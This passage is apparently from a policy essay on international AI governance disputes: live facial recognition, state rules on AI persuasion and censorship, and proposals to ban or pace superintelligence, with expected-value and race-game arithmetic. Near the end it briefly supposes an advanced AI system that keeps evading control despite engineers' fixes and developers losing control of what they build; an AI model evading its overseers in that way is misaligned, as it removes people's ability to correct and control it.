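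The best argument for treating live facial recognition as ordinary policing is that officers have always looked for wanted people in crowds. A constable doesn't need a judge's permission to compare a photograph with passing faces, and a camera does the same job faster and without getting tired. Crime victims also have rights, and the EU concedes, by making exceptions to its own ban, that the technology can save lives.

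The reply is that checking faces faster changes what the police can do. Before facial recognition, no force could afford to check every face at every station, so people could go to a union meeting or a clinic without the state keeping a record. Once facial recognition cameras are in place, adding another name to the list costs almost nothing. People who know this may stay away from a protest even if nobody is looking for them.

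Better cameras would settle only part of the dispute. Suppose they scan a million people, including 20 whom the police want, and correctly spot 18 of those:

| False matches | Innocent people flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 95% |

At the top of the table, most of the people an officer stops have done nothing. That objection has nearly disappeared by the bottom, but the improvement would help a police force looking for dissidents just as much as one looking for murderers.

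In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police apparently used facial recognition to correctly identify and later arrest him, and a court fined him for failing to give notice of a demonstration. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, but by then Russia was no longer a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

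This dispute therefore stems mainly from differing values and from some governments' interest in watching their opponents. Courts can shift the dispute in countries where the government obeys their rulings. In 2020 England's Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The judges did not reject the technology itself, so the police could keep using it under better rules.

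A wrongful imprisonment might lead a democracy to adopt stricter limits, while a bombing by someone the cameras could have recognised might lead it to abandon them. Between governments, the most realistic bargain is probably for democracies to agree not to export systems they ban at home, which would also address EDRi's complaint about European companies. Even supporters of red lines at the Athens Roundtable's London session did not expect every country to adopt rights-based limits.

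### Who decides what is manipulation

AI can already out-argue elite debaters, so any government has reason to worry about who uses AI to persuade its citizens. Governments are likely to disagree, however, about which kinds of persuasion to stop.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. The same article forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A German official could agree to the ban on promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred but would regard the ban on inciting subversion as political censorship. A Chinese official would see both bans as protecting the public from serious disorder.

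Democracies disagree about this among themselves too. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Its supporters see this as a safeguard against foreign interference. In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, accused European governments of suppressing opinions they disliked. That December, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country.

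A safeguard and an act of censorship can look identical from outside, because in both cases an official decides that certain speech is harmful, a company removes it, and most people never see it. They differ in whether an independent court can reverse the decision and whether the opposition is free to criticise it. People therefore call the result protection or censorship depending on whether they trust those institutions.

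Supporters of government controls on AI disinformation argue that without them, the unelected owners of the leading models and platforms decide what millions of people read. A well-funded campaign could also run thousands of AI persuaders around the clock. Opponents answer that a government is the worst possible judge of disinformation, since it most wants to apply that label to criticism that might remove it from office. They add that when a government removes a story it considers false, the public loses the chance to see if the government was wrong.

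Knowing how many votes an AI campaign can change would be useful, but it would not settle who should judge the campaign. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. Some people thought the court was defending democracy, while US Vice President JD Vance thought it had cancelled an election on flimsy evidence. The campaign relied more on social media accounts than on AI, but an AI campaign would probably divide people in the same way.

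Governments are more likely to agree on a rule against disguising AI-generated content than on a rule against manipulation. The EU and China have both adopted rules that require labels on certain AI-generated content. Labelling content doesn't require anyone to decide whether it is true, so governments that disagree about propaganda could still recognise each other's labels. But the data inside a label can help identify who made a video, which is useful to a voter checking a fake speech but dangerous for a dissident.

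The Strategic Foresight Group thinks governments already agree that manipulation is an urgent risk, but the experts who met in London struggled even to define it. Agreement seems possible within a few years on labels, but not on what people may say with them.

### Whether to build something smarter than people

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably. A laboratory could help to establish that consensus, but even a perfect safety proof would not be enough, because lifting the ban would also require the public's consent.

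The draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the following month shows what a ban might involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track the chips used for them. It would also prohibit some research, since better methods could let developers get the same results with less computing power. This would be drastic, because it would outlaw some scientific work before anyone had turned it into a product.

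*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) calls for a managed pace instead of a ban. People could keep using AI, researchers could study each generation of models before developers built the next, and governments could adjust the speed as they learned more. This approach also avoids having to define superintelligence in a treaty. But somebody still has to decide how fast is too fast, and a company that slows down alone may only fall behind its competitors. People who want a ban would add that slowing down only delays the arrival of something nobody can control.

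Others think delay is the greater danger. President Trump worries about losing ground to China, and many developing countries worry about falling further behind rich ones. And if AI could cure common diseases, some people alive now would die because of the delay.

This last argument deserves some arithmetic. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, so that each year of delay costs 30 million lives. Suppose also that a year of safety research lowers the chance that superintelligence kills all 8 billion people alive:

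- From 10 to 9 per cent: the delay saves 1% × 8 billion = 80 million expected lives, so waiting is better
- From 10 to 9.9 per cent: it saves 0.1% × 8 billion = 8 million, so waiting is worse
- The two are equal when the chance falls by 30 million ÷ 8 billion = about 0.4 percentage points

Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth, but it is a question of fact, so evidence that safety research was working or had stalled would shift views on both sides. The calculation also assumes that developers would use the extra year for safety and that no rival would ignore the delay.

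A calculation of expected benefit that counts only people alive now leaves out values that some people consider decisive. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a long delay for a tiny reduction in risk. Others reject the whole approach because they think a company has no right to gamble with everyone's lives, whatever the expected benefit.

The race between the United States and China is mainly a conflict of interest, and evidence could do more to ease it than to settle disagreements over surveillance or censorship. In the version of the Alder and Birch example where racing alone is worth 5 and joint restraint is worth 4, Alder races even if it is certain that Birch will stop. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the winner loses control of what it builds and gets nothing. Racing alone is then worth 5 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 4 once *q* is above 20 per cent. Evidence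 that the risk is this high would give each developer a reason to stop if it were certain the other would too, even if neither became kinder or more trustworthy.

A clear demonstration that an advanced system kept evading control after competent engineers had tried to fix it could therefore shift this dispute. The July break-in fell short of that, because ordinary security failures explain much of it. Finding a reliable way to keep such systems under control would weaken the case for a ban, but it would probably satisfy only the first of the 2025 statement's conditions.

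The most useful agreement would be between the United States and China, with each accepting limits that the other could check, although most of the methods for checking need years more research. The treaty's drafters think it could work technically if governments adopted it now, but they admit that the political will does not yet exist. Managing the pace of development has better prospects, since several chief executives have asked for it to slow. They have mostly asked for everyone to slow down together, so a company that slowed down alone would take a considerable risk.
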